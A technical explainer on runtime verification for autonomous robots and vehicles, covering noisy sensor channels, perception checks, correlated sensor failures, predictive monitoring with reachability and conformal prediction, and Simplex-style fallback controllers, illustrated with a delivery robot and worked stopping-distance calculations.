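A correct monitor with the right rule can still give the wrong verdict, because it checks measurements, which can differ from the world. Suppose the delivery robot finds obstacles with a camera and a neural network that lists the objects in each image and their distances. A pedestrian steps out 0.9 metres ahead, and the network fails to list her. The nearest object it does list is a wall 12 metres away. The robot needs 1.05 metres to stop, so the monitor reports a comfortable robustness value of 12 − 1.05 = 10.95 metres. The true value is 0.9 − 1.05 = −0.15 metres, which means the robot has broken its rule.

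An object missing from the monitor's view is the hardest case. Noise and lost messages are easier to handle because engineers can often state in advance how bad they can get.

### Lost, repeated and altered messages

Readings travel from sensors to the monitor over a channel that may damage them. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention that messages from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order, and that dropped telemetry from drones causes spurious readings, which force engineers to tune monitors by hand. Their framework is a logic called EDMon. It extends LTL with operators for what a finite trace settles and for four kinds of damage:

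- Stutter repeats a reading.
- Loss drops a reading.
- Reordering swaps two neighbouring readings.
- Corruption replaces a reading with a different one.

When the channel to a monitor loses or corrupts readings, the main question is which of the monitor's verdicts can still be trusted. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct even though the channel has altered the trace. For example, a robot may be required never to exceed two metres per second. If the channel only loses readings, "violated" is trustworthy, because any reading above the limit that arrives must have been sent. "Not yet decided" is not trustworthy, because the channel may have dropped the one reading that showed the breach. If the channel can corrupt readings, "violated" is no longer trustworthy either. Kauffman and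 colleagues show that if a verdict is trustworthy after one fault of a given kind, it is trustworthy after any number of faults of that kind.

When a verdict isn't trustworthy, a limit on the number of faults can still help. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if the channel corrupts at most l readings, seeing an event k + l times shows that it happened at least k times. Suppose a robot must return for inspection after its bumper has touched something three times, and the channel may corrupt two readings. If five touches are reported, at least three were real. If none are reported, there were fewer than three. With one to four reports, the monitor can't determine whether the robot has reached its limit. Ferguson and colleagues also prove that five is the lowest threshold that rules out false alarms, but with that threshold, a robot that has touched three things will keep driving if the channel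 happens to work perfectly.

Without a limit on the faults, the monitor can't establish anything about the past, because a mixture of loss, corruption and stutter can turn any non-empty trace into any other. Engineers who know the channel have to supply that limit.

The framework is so far purely theoretical. Existing tools such as R2U2 and RTLola can't read EDMon formulas, and Ferguson and colleagues translate only some rules back into a language these tools accept. The rules they translate include the counting rule, since "at least five reported touches" can be written as an ordinary LTL formula.

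### Readings with a margin of error

Most monitoring tools also treat each number that arrives as exact. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, instead split a sensor's error into two parts. One is a fixed offset Δ, such as a calibration error, which is unknown but the same in every reading. The other is a random error ε, which changes each time:

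reading = true value + Δ + ε

Engineers only have to state how large each part of a reading's error can be. Replacing every reading with an interval can give too wide a range, because interval arithmetic ignores errors that two readings share. For example, if x lies between −10 and 10, x − x is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −20 to 20.

Finkbeiner and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that works out its position by adding up the distances it has driven. Each distance has the same offset of up to 0.9 and a random error of up to 0.1. If the robot drives out and back, the offset cancels and the position is uncertain by at most 0.2, whereas interval arithmetic gives 2.0. Their language, RLola, extends Lola, the language on which RTLola builds, and keeps each error as a symbol so that shared errors can cancel.

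A live monitor cannot store every past equation, so it evaluates each moment separately and can miss a violation. The warehouse monitor raises an alarm when more than 65% of the robot's possible positions lie outside the permitted area. At two points on one route, the share was too small to trigger an alarm. An analysis of the whole recording found that the robot could have been inside the area at the first point only if the offset was positive, which contradicted the reading at the second point. The robot must therefore have left the area at least once. This analysis is too slow for live use and did not finish within an hour on a recording of a car trip with about 5,500 events.

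The 65% is a compromise between false alarms and missed violations. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) use a monitor that never misses a violation as long as the sensor errors stay within their stated limits. They tested it on a simulated five-joint robot arm that had to stay out of a forbidden region. The monitor maintains a shape, called a zonotope, that contains every state of the arm consistent with the readings. Each new reading makes the shape more complicated, so the monitor regularly replaces it with a simpler, slightly larger one. The true state always stays inside the shape, and the monitor missed no violation in about 700,000 events.

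The extra size causes false alarms. At one memory limit, the best single method of simplifying the shape raised them in 29.68% of harmless events. When the monitor picked the best of four methods at each step, the rate fell to 1.96%. A small neural network that makes the choice faster gave 5.08%, and a vote of three such networks gave 1.92%. Krsmanović and colleagues count an alarm as false only if a monitor that never simplifies its shape would not have raised it, so these rates leave out false alarms caused by the sensor error itself.

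### Signals that no sensor provides

Some constraints concern things the monitor cannot measure, such as a fault inside a sealed component. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) point out that a monitor typically observes only part of what a system does, so its verdicts may be inconclusive. Knowledge of how the system works can fill some of the gaps. In *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) give the monitor an assumption, which is a state machine with clocks that describes how the system can behave. The monitor discards every possible history that contradicts the assumption or the observations. If all the remaining histories lead to the same verdict, it reports that verdict.

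Their main example uses abstract events, but it fits a brake that tests itself. The rule requires the brake to pass a test within the first ten seconds and have no internal fault in the first twenty. No sensor reports faults, so the monitor relies on the assumption that none occurs in the first second or in the ten seconds after a passed test. The monitor receives a pass at the start, another between seconds 6 and 7, and a third between seconds 15 and 16. Each pass rules out a fault for the next ten seconds, and these periods overlap even if the timestamps are off by a second. The monitor can therefore report "satisfied" at second 16, four seconds before the deadline.

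If the observations contradict the assumption, the monitor gives a fourth verdict, "out-of-model". Engineers can then see that their description of the system is wrong, but only if the contradiction shows up in the observations. If the brake does develop a fault three seconds after passing a test, the monitor will receive no sign of it and will report "satisfied". Engineers therefore need separate evidence for any assumption that links a hidden event to a visible one, for example from inspecting brakes after they have passed the test.

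*Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) applies a similar idea to missing and imprecise numbers, and tests it on car emissions and heart rates. For some kinds of data, including true-or-false values, the monitor needs only a fixed amount of memory and still reaches every conclusion that a full record would allow.

### Checking what a neural network perceives

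All these methods need a statement of how wrong the input can be. Nobody can give a useful one for a network that may miss a pedestrian entirely. When that happens, the network's list of objects contains no distance for the pedestrian, so the mistake can't be treated as a small error in distance. Schirmer and colleagues therefore treat such a network as a black box and monitor its inputs and outputs.

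**Out-of-distribution detection** compares each new input image with the training images and raises an alarm if the difference is large. It usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images so that similar scenes get similar lists. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two detectors that learn from the embeddings of earlier images. PCA-kmeans groups embeddings from successful runs into clusters and measures how far a new one is from the nearest cluster. logpZO fits a probability model to the embeddings and scores how unusual a new one is.

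Such a detector can catch a dirty lens, snow or a kind of street missing from the training data, but not a mistake on an ordinary-looking image, such as failing to see a pedestrian in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. It may also raise an alarm about Christmas lights that don't confuse the network.

**Uncertainty estimates** measure how confident the network is. The network may give each detected object a confidence score, or engineers may run several networks and measure how much they disagree. This helps with ambiguous images, such as a shape that could be a child or a bin. It fails when the network gives a wrong answer high confidence. Scores for detected objects also don't help with a pedestrian the network misses, unless it also scores the parts of the image where it detects nothing.

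A monitor can check the network's output for **consistency over time**. If the network detects a pedestrian two metres ahead in five images but not in the sixth, she is probably still there, and an ordinary temporal rule can flag the omission. The same kind of rule catches an object that jumps four metres in a tenth of a second. But these rules miss errors that are the same in every image, such as never detecting the pedestrian or always mistaking a life-sized poster for a person.

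Checking **consistency between sensors** can catch a persistent error. The robot might compare the speed of its wheels with the speed at which the scene moves past the camera. A mismatch shows that something is wrong, but with only two sources the monitor can't determine which is wrong. The check also covers only quantities that both sensors measure, so it can't reveal that the camera has missed a pedestrian.

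An independent sensor is the most direct way to catch a pedestrian the camera missed. If a laser scanner measures something solid at 0.9 metres and the camera's object list has nothing nearer than 12 metres, the monitor can detect the mismatch. Schirmer and colleagues recommend comparing a network's output with "assured" sensors, meaning those with enough evidence of careful development. The scanner must cover the same area as the camera, and its data should reach the monitor directly. If the robot first merges both sensors' data into one list of objects and the monitor reads only that list, an error in the merging can hide the pedestrian from both the robot and the monitor. How the robot should respond to a mismatch depends on the design of its fallback.

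### Rules made from reference images

These checks test whether perception is working, but many rules also depend on concepts that no sensor measures, such as "the gripper is holding the object". Engineers normally train an extra network to recognise each concept, and each network can make its own mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues propose embedding temporal logic (ETL), which replaces these networks with reference images.

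An engineer chooses one or more reference pictures that show the concept, and an existing image network turns them into embeddings. During the run, the monitor embeds each new camera image and measures its distance to the nearest reference embedding. The concept counts as present if this distance is at most a threshold. The engineer can combine such statements with "always", "eventually" and "until" as usual, and the threshold minus the distance serves as a robustness value.

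In one example, the rule is that the robot arm must not be grasping the object, and the reference images show an arm that isn't grasping it. Over four images, the distance from the reference images rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so the first three images satisfy the rule by a shrinking margin. The fourth, in which the arm has grasped the object, violates it by about 0.02.

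The monitor's reports depend on a distance threshold, which Kapoor and colleagues set in two ways, both using example runs with known answers. The balanced threshold gives the best F1 score, which combines the share of real events found with the share of reports that are right. A perfect monitor scores 1. The cautious threshold is meant to avoid missed events. For each example run, they record the largest distance at which the concept was present, then pick one of the largest of these values. With 40 runs and an accepted risk of 10%, they pick the 37th smallest. The monitor then has at least a 90% chance of catching every image that shows the concept in a new run, provided that run comes from the same conditions as the examples.

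They tested the method on a simulated car and a simulated robot arm, among other tasks. The table converts their results into the share of real events that the monitor missed and the share of its reports that were false.

| Event to recognise | Missed, balanced threshold | False reports, balanced threshold | Missed, cautious threshold | False reports, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches its goal | 17% | 13% | 7% | 21% |
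| Car comes too close to an obstacle | 6% | 31% | 8% | 30% |
| Arm grasps an object | 0.1% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 2.4% |
| Arm places an object | 0% | 9.9% | 8.4% | 7.4% |

The cautious threshold reduced misses for only one of the four events, the one Kapoor and colleagues highlight. It missed the obstacle, the event that matters most for safety, slightly more often than the balanced threshold did. This can happen because the cautious threshold's guarantee allows misses in up to one run in ten, and a balanced threshold can miss fewer than that.

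The obstacle results also show why overall accuracy is a poor measure for a safety monitor. The monitor was right in 96.5% of images, yet nearly a third of its reports that the car was too close were false. Judging from these figures, the car was too close in only about 7% of images, so false reports in about 3% of the other images were enough to produce that share.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared ETL with PCA-kmeans and logpZO on three tasks for a simulated arm (stacking blocks, sorting them by colour, and moving an object past a wall). ETL had the best average F1 score, 0.817, against 0.790 for logpZO and 0.751 for PCA-kmeans. Its lead was small, and logpZO scored higher on the wall task, with 0.992 to ETL's 0.961. No method scored above 0.6 on sorting. They report only the combined F1 score for this comparison, so readers can't tell whether a method tends to miss failures or raise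 false alarms.

On recordings of real robot arms, Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. Across five tasks, ETL scored 0.813 on average and Qwen 0.390. ETL got the order of the steps right in four tasks and Qwen in two, though Qwen did slightly better on the longest task, which had four steps. The paper calls Qwen2-VL state of the art, but the version tested has only two billion parameters and comes from a model family published in 2024. Today's best models are far stronger, so the result is weak evidence of how ETL compares with them.

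The monitor did worst in a further test on 15 real recordings of an arm grasping an object and then releasing it. It detected every image that showed a release, but 84% of its release reports were false. An open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go of it. Kapoor and colleagues note that the monitor still got the order of grasp and release right in every recording. This is weak evidence, because every recording contained a grasp followed by a release and the monitor reported a release in nearly every image, so it only had to detect a grasp to get the order right.

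ETL works well when the image network clearly separates the situations that the rule needs to distinguish. For the real recordings, Kapoor and colleagues used a network trained on the same collection of robot data because it separated the scenes better than general-purpose networks. A pavement robot might need its own network. ETL still depends on the camera, so it can't recognise a pedestrian who doesn't appear in the camera image.

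### When two sensors fail together

The usual safeguard against a wrong or incomplete view is redundancy. Suppose a camera system and a laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only one time in a million, which may be good enough.

But misses tend to cluster in difficult conditions. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in fog and account for half of each sensor's misses. In fog, each sensor misses one pedestrian in 20. Even if nothing else links their misses, both sensors miss one pedestrian in 400 in fog, or about one in 40,000 overall. That is 25 times the rate given by the simple calculation, although each sensor's overall miss rate is unchanged.

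Besides fog, a wrong clock or a power failure can affect both sensors at once, and so can mud if they sit behind the same window. An attacker may also try to deceive both. Two neural networks that process the same camera image share every fault of the camera, and if they learned from the same pictures, they may also share gaps in their training. If those pictures contain hardly any people in wheelchairs, both networks may miss a person who uses one, even if their designs are different. Because the networks agree, a check that looks for disagreement won't catch the error.

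Ferguson and colleagues' framework shows why it helps to have channels with different kinds of fault. Suppose two channels report a drone's waypoints. One may swap two neighbouring reports once, and the other may corrupt one report. Both deliver A, B, C. If the first channel had swapped two of these, the true order would differ from A, B, C in two places. The second channel can alter only one report, so it could not have delivered A, B, C as well. The drone must therefore have reached A and then B, but C remains uncertain because the first channel may have swapped it with the next report. If both channels can corrupt a report, they may have altered the same one in the same way, so their agreement proves much less.

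For sensors, this favours pairs that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar, over two cameras. Engineers must still decide how to combine them. If the robot brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, it hits a pedestrian only when both miss, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, it has fewer false alarms, but it won't brake for a pedestrian if either sensor misses them. Engineers under pressure to reduce unnecessary stops may choose the second rule and lose most of the protection that the second sensor was meant to add.

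Demonstrating independence also takes a lot of testing. By a standard statistical rule, a sensor needs about 3,000 encounters without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. Showing directly that a pair misses fewer than one in a million takes about three million encounters. Testing each sensor separately and multiplying the results assumes the independence that is in doubt. It is probably better to use limited testing to count how often the sensors fail together under conditions that could affect both.

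A monitor can also check for the shared cause. Schirmer and colleagues include environmental limits, and the limits within which perception is dependable, among the things a monitor can check. The delivery robot could measure visibility and treat anything below 50 metres as a violation, without having to determine whether either sensor has missed someone. This works for causes that engineers have thought of and can measure, such as fog, but not for a gap in the training data that nobody has noticed.

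## How can a monitor warn before a constraint is broken?

If the delivery robot's rule were "never touch an obstacle", its monitor could report a violation only at the moment of impact, too late to protect the cyclist. Ferrando notes that late detection can lead to unsafe behaviour in any autonomous system.

The stopping-distance rule gives an earlier verdict, but still a late one, because once the robot has broken it, braking alone can't prevent a collision with a stationary bicycle. The robot has to slow down earlier to keep the rule, so the monitor has to assess the future part of the trace. It can determine whether a violation is already certain, whether one is possible, or how likely one is.

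### When a violation has become inevitable

Without a model of the system, a monitor has to allow for every continuation of the trace, including impossible ones, such as an empty battery that is full a second later. In *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification*, Leucker proposes that the monitor consider only the continuations that a model of the system allows, so that it can reach a verdict earlier.

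Doing this with an exact model would take a lot of computation, because before the first event the monitor would have to determine whether every possible run keeps the rule, which is the model-checking problem. Leucker therefore uses a simplified model that allows more runs than the real system does. The verdicts remain correct because the monitor still considers every real continuation, but some verdicts come later. In the worst case, the size of the monitor still grows exponentially with the size of the model.

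*General Anticipatory Runtime Verification*, by Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in a house with four rooms. Its battery must not fall below 5% unless the robot is in room 0, where the charger is. Room 3 has no door to room 0, so the robot has to go back through another room, and each step uses at least 3% of the battery. If the robot is in room 3 with 7.5%, it has not broken the rule yet, but it will have at most 4.5% in the next room, so the monitor reports the violation immediately.

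This warning comes before the violation, but by then the robot can no longer prevent it. Hipler and colleagues therefore also have the monitor check each possible next step. Suppose the robot is in room 1 with 10% battery. Entering room 3 would leave it with 7%, less than the 8% it needs there, so the monitor rules out room 3 and the robot's planner can choose room 0 instead. But the monitor assumes the best case, so a thick carpet that uses up 6% in one step, or a closed door, could still strand the robot after a move the monitor allowed.

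For rules that involve arithmetic, no program can always detect the earliest moment at which a violation becomes inevitable. Hipler and colleagues' tool approximates, so it may report some violations later than necessary, but it doesn't report false ones if its assumptions are true. When the readings were uncertain, it took up to 384 milliseconds per step on average, during which the delivery robot would travel 58 centimetres. In a separate simulation, a monitor of this kind computed safe steering angles for a small wheeled robot, and the robot avoided all obstacles even with a 30% margin of uncertainty in the readings.

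Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, try to reduce the computation needed. The usual method builds a complete state machine for the rule before the run starts, which may never finish for a long rule. Their method instead rewrites the rule after each event, keeping only what remains to be satisfied, and tests whether any continuation could satisfy it. Suppose a counter must rise at every step and equal 2 at some point. If it goes from 0 to 3, the rule can no longer be satisfied, because the counter would have to fall to reach 2. On rules without arithmetic, the new method handled 18% more benchmark problems than the state machine, but took about twice as long on problems both could handle. Running both in parallel handled about 30% more.

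### Every state the system could enter

Around people, a monitor should warn before a violation is certain. For example, the robot should allow for a pedestrian who might step in front of it. In reachability analysis, a program computes every state that the robot, or someone near it, could enter within a time horizon. The monitor raises an alarm if any of these states would break the constraint.

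Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a very simple model for other road users, which assumes only a maximum speed. After t seconds, a person with maximum speed v could be anywhere in a disc of radius vt. For a pedestrian who moves at up to 2 metres per second, the disc grows like this:

| Time ahead | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 1 metre | 3 square metres |
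| 1 second | 2 metres | 13 square metres |
| 2 seconds | 4 metres | 50 square metres |
| 3 seconds | 6 metres | 113 square metres |

If the pedestrian is in the middle of a pavement three metres wide, the disc covers the full width after 0.75 seconds. A robot that must stay out of the disc for the next three seconds could hardly ever pass anyone. The disc correctly includes the places a pedestrian could reach by jumping to either side, but most pedestrians don't jump sideways.

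Engineers can shrink the set by adding assumptions. Gruber and Althoff use two further models for cars, one that limits acceleration and one that assumes the driver stays in lane. If each model covers everything the other car might really do, the overlap of their sets does too, and it is smaller. When a driver breaks one of the assumed traffic rules, the program relaxes or drops that assumption. To save time, it starts with the simplest model and adds the others only if it can't yet rule out a collision. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the traffic rules.

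The other remedy is to verify only a short horizon. Gruber and Althoff's car plans a long route based on what other road users will probably do, but verifies only the next part of it and a manoeuvre that would then bring the car to safety. *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) computes the complete set of possible motions for only the first half second and uses samples of likely motion after that, because using complete sets over the whole horizon would make planning too cautious.

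Sets based on how a vehicle has recently been moving are smaller still, but they can be wrong. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) tested such sets in simulation. They contained the other vehicle's position every time at the first step ahead, but only 77% of the time at the tenth. Most errors occurred when the vehicle began a new manoeuvre. The paper describes this as acceptable because the program updates its predictions before the later steps arrive. But the errors are acceptable only if the robot can still react after the update, and it has the least time to react when the other vehicle manoeuvres suddenly.

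Computing the sets also uses some of the warning time. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, simulated a small vehicle whose steering, acceleration and other properties were uncertain by 10 to 18%. Computing where it could be 1.65 seconds later took 0.457 seconds, more than a quarter of that time. Their faster method computes only how far the vehicle can move in one direction, such as towards the robot, and takes 0.154 seconds. In the directions they report, its answer was up to 9 centimetres short of the full set, so a careful engineer would add a margin of at least that much.

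A program can also work backwards from a collision to find all the states from which the robot can no longer avoid it. For a robot that can only brake, with a stationary obstacle ahead, these are the states in which the gap is shorter than the stopping distance. The calculation is slow for more complicated machines, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a robot exploring an unknown place would need to repeat it after every sensor update. Engineers therefore mostly do the calculation in advance.

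### Measuring how wrong the forecasts are

A monitor can also forecast what will probably happen and allow for the forecast's usual error. Some rules, such as "every request is eventually answered", can't be decided from any finite trace, so the monitor's verdict would stay "unknown" forever. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) proposes giving a probabilistic prediction and a confidence score instead.

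For rules with deadlines, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a safety margin. It works with any forecasting program, including a neural network that nobody understands. A forecast from a digital twin would also do. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers record many runs of the system and use some of them to train a program that predicts the rest of a run from its beginning.
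2. They set aside n other runs for calibration. For each one, they compute the robustness value of the predicted run and subtract the robustness value of the real one. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and pick the one numbered (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, where δ is the failure probability they accept. With 99 runs and a δ of 0.05, this is 100 × 0.95, so they pick the 95th smallest.
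4. During a new run, the monitor subtracts this error from the predicted robustness value. If the result is positive, it gives the all-clear. Otherwise it warns.

Suppose the 95th smallest error for the delivery robot is 0.4 metres. If the forecast margin is 0.6 metres, the monitor subtracts 0.4, gets 0.2 and gives the all-clear. If the forecast margin is 0.3 metres, the result is −0.1 and the monitor warns, even though the forecast itself shows no violation.

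The method works because the new run is of the same kind as the original 99. If engineers sorted all 100 errors by size, the new run's error would be equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so the chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest original error is at least 95%. The same formula gives the cautious threshold for reference images, the 37th smallest of 40 values.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 fighter that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and a δ of 0.05. The margin was large enough in 96 of 100 test runs, and the aircraft stayed above 750 metres every time the monitor predicted it would. They also tested two controllers for a simulated car that had to stay near the centre of its lane, with 200 calibration runs for each. The margin was large enough in 95 of 100 test runs for each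 controller, though in one run the car broke the rule after the monitor had predicted it would not.

A second version of the method puts a margin around each predicted position instead of around the final robustness value, so engineers can see which part of the rule is at risk, and when. But it has to divide δ among all the predicted moments. For the F-16's 200 moments, that leaves 0.00025 each, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. This version was more conservative than the first on the F-16, and Lindemann and colleagues did not try it on the car because they had too few runs.

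### What the 95% leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over runs like the calibration runs, but not necessarily in each situation separately. Suppose 90% of the delivery robot's runs are on dry pavements and 10% are on wet ones. If the margin is large enough in 99% of the dry runs but only 59% of the wet runs, the average is still 95%.

It also covers only one check per run. If the monitor checks ten times a second, each check may have a 95% chance of being right, but the chance that all are right may be much lower. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) reports separate results for calibration at a random moment and over a whole episode. Whole-episode calibration is closer to what a robot on patrol needs.

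If the robot breaks its rule in 4% of runs, a monitor could give the all-clear in every one of them and still meet its 95% guarantee, which allows it to fail in 5% of runs. This problem matters most for rare accidents. To be sure of catching most violations, engineers have to set δ, the allowed failure rate, well below the share of runs that contain a violation. If that share is one in 1,000, setting δ equal to it requires at least 999 calibration runs, and a useful δ requires many more.

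The largest assumption is that the new run resembles the calibration runs. Most calibration runs come from simulators, which differ from real streets. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, allow for a limited difference, ε. In their experiments, ε is the most that the probability of any event may differ between the two settings. The monitor must then use a larger error, the one at position (n + 1)(1 − δ + ε) in the sorted list. With 99 runs and a δ of 0.05, the monitor uses the 95th error if ε is 0, the 97th if ε is 0.02, and the 99th, which is the largest, if ε is 0.04. If ε is 0.05 or more, no finite margin is enough, however many runs there are.

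Zhao and colleagues tested this on simulated drones flying past obstacles to a goal. The drones' target speed was 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. This change of less than 2% produced an estimated ε of 0.172, close to the δ of 0.2 they had set. With 500 calibration runs, the monitor had to use the 487th smallest error instead of the 401st. The resulting margin was large enough in more than the guaranteed 80% of test runs on average. In a related test with a rule about communication among five drones, the ordinary method fell short of 80%.

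They also compared three forecasting programs at a target of 70%. The margin was large enough in 87% of runs for the least accurate program, and in 78% and 69% for the other two. The least accurate program scored highest because its large past errors produced a large margin. A monitor with such a large margin rarely misses a violation, but it warns about many runs that would have stayed within the limits.

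Engineers also have to know ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing calibration and test runs, but engineers who have never run the robot on wet leaves can't do that. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble a small set of runs from the new setting. The paper uses this weighting to learn STL rules from data, not for monitoring. A monitor could probably use it too, but would still need some data from the new setting.

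Other recent work uses forecasts to make decisions. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a negative worst-case robustness value triggers a safety override. In Ulus's *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future* (2026), the monitor uses the past trace to determine which requirements now apply, then discards the predicted continuations that would break them, and the robot can choose among the rest.

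### Warning time, false alarms and missed violations

An earlier warning gives the robot more time to react but relies on a less certain forecast. The delivery robot travels 1.5 metres in a second. To warn one second before the robot breaks its stopping-distance rule, the monitor must therefore raise the alarm at 2.55 metres instead of 1.05. If forecasts that far ahead need a margin of 0.3 metres, the alarm distance rises to 2.85 metres. On a busy pavement, many people come that close and then step aside, and each may cause a false alarm. A smaller margin would prevent some of these alarms, but the monitor would miss more of the people who don't step aside.

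A monitor checks so often that even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one of every 100,000 checks, it will raise one about every 2.8 hours. A fleet of 100 robots would produce one about every 100 seconds. The best false-alarm rate that Krsmanović and colleagues reported for their robot arm was 1.92% of harmless events. If each event were one check, that rate would mean a false alarm about every five seconds at ten checks a second.

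Real dangers are much rarer. If the robot faces one every 1,000 hours, its operator receives about 360 false alarms for each real one, and will probably stop taking them seriously. The δ in conformal prediction doesn't help here, because it limits how often the margin is too small, not how often the monitor warns unnecessarily.

The calculation treats each false alarm as a separate event, but a misleading reflection may affect several checks in a row. If a typical false alarm lasts five checks, the same error rate produces one interruption about every 14 hours. Engineers can also require three alarms in a row before the robot reacts. This removes most alarms caused by a single bad reading, but not those caused by a reflection that lasts half a second. It also delays every real warning by 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 30 centimetres.

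False alarms are fairly easy to measure because every uneventful hour of driving provides data, but missed violations are harder. By the same statistical rule as for sensors, engineers need about 300 violations, each preceded by a timely warning, to show that a monitor misses fewer than one in 100. Staging 300 near-collisions with real pedestrians would be too dangerous, so most of this evidence has to come from simulation.

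## What should the system do when the monitor raises an alarm?

The delivery robot can respond to most alarms by stopping, because a robot standing still on a pavement rarely hurts anyone. But if a car stops on a motorway, a lorry may run into it, and an aeroplane can't stop in the air. Engineers therefore have to design the response along with the monitor. The response can range from changing one command to handing the whole machine to a different program.

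### Switching to a simpler controller

Engineers use the term runtime assurance for an arrangement in which a monitor can take control from a program they don't trust and give it to one they do. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purpose was to test new and complex controllers safely on machines where a failure would be dangerous. It has three parts:

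- The high-performance controller runs the machine in normal operation. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to analyse. It may do no more than brake to a halt.
- The monitor checks the state of the machine and determines which of the two is in control.

The design is sound only if the monitor switches to the fallback controller while that controller can still recover. Engineers work out in advance which states (combinations of position, speed and so on) the fallback can bring the machine back to safety from. Before each command takes effect, the monitor predicts the resulting state and lets the command through only if the fallback could recover from it. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately from the present state, which passed the same test one step earlier. A machine that starts in a recoverable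 state therefore always stays in one.

This argument holds no matter how the high-performance controller behaves, as long as the sensor readings are correct, the prediction covers everything the machine might do before the next check, and the fallback performs as well as the engineers calculated.

### How much room does the fallback need?

Take a robot car that drives at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. Its fallback controller brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. By the same formula as for the delivery robot, it needs 15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 21.75 metres to stop, so the monitor must act before the gap shrinks to that distance. Small changes to the car or the road change the figure a lot:

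| Speed | Delay | Braking | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 0.2 s | 6 m/s² | 21.75 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 26.25 m |
| 15 m/s | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 33.75 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.2 s | 4 m/s² | 31.1 m |
| 15 m/s | 0.2 s | 3 m/s² | 40.5 m |
| 30 m/s | 0.2 s | 6 m/s² | 81 m |

A monitor that checks ten times a second also has to allow for the 1.5 metres the car travels between checks, so it should act at 23.25 metres at the latest. If it acts at 20 metres, the car still hits the lorry, at 4.6 metres per second. The collision is worse if the monitor is set for braking at 6 m/s² but the wet road allows only 3 m/s². It then acts at 21.75 metres as planned, and the car hits the lorry at 10.6 metres per second, or 38 km/h.

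The fallback is also useless if the same fault disables both it and the main controller. Nesti and colleagues run the two on one chip but separate them with a hypervisor, a program that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs Linux and the neural network. The other runs the monitor and the fallback, and handles the sensors and motors. If the first crashes or suffers a cyberattack, the monitor and fallback keep working. The monitor can also switch to the fallback when the neural network responds too late, which matters because neural networks' response times can vary a lot.

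### Choosing among several fallbacks

If engineers underestimate what the fallback can recover from, the monitor switches sooner than necessary. One remedy is to have more than one fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex system built for a small wheeled robot that had to stay within one metre of its planned path, as a parcel robot on a pavement might. Its two fallbacks are versions of the same path-following program, with top speeds of 1 and 1.5 metres per second. The slower one can recover from more states, but the faster one usually recovers sooner.

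Jäger and colleagues calculated in advance which states each fallback can recover from, separately for different bends in the path. During a run, the monitor checks the bends ahead and uses only the states that are safe for all of them. The main controller stays in charge as long as at least one fallback could take over. During a recovery, the monitor can switch from the slower fallback to the faster one.

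They tested this by reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds in 1,000 simulated runs, and the robot never strayed more than a metre from the path. When the monitor stepped in, the robot was on average 0.44 metres from the path with both fallbacks, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with each one alone. Adding the second fallback therefore let the robot drift only a few centimetres further before the monitor stepped in.

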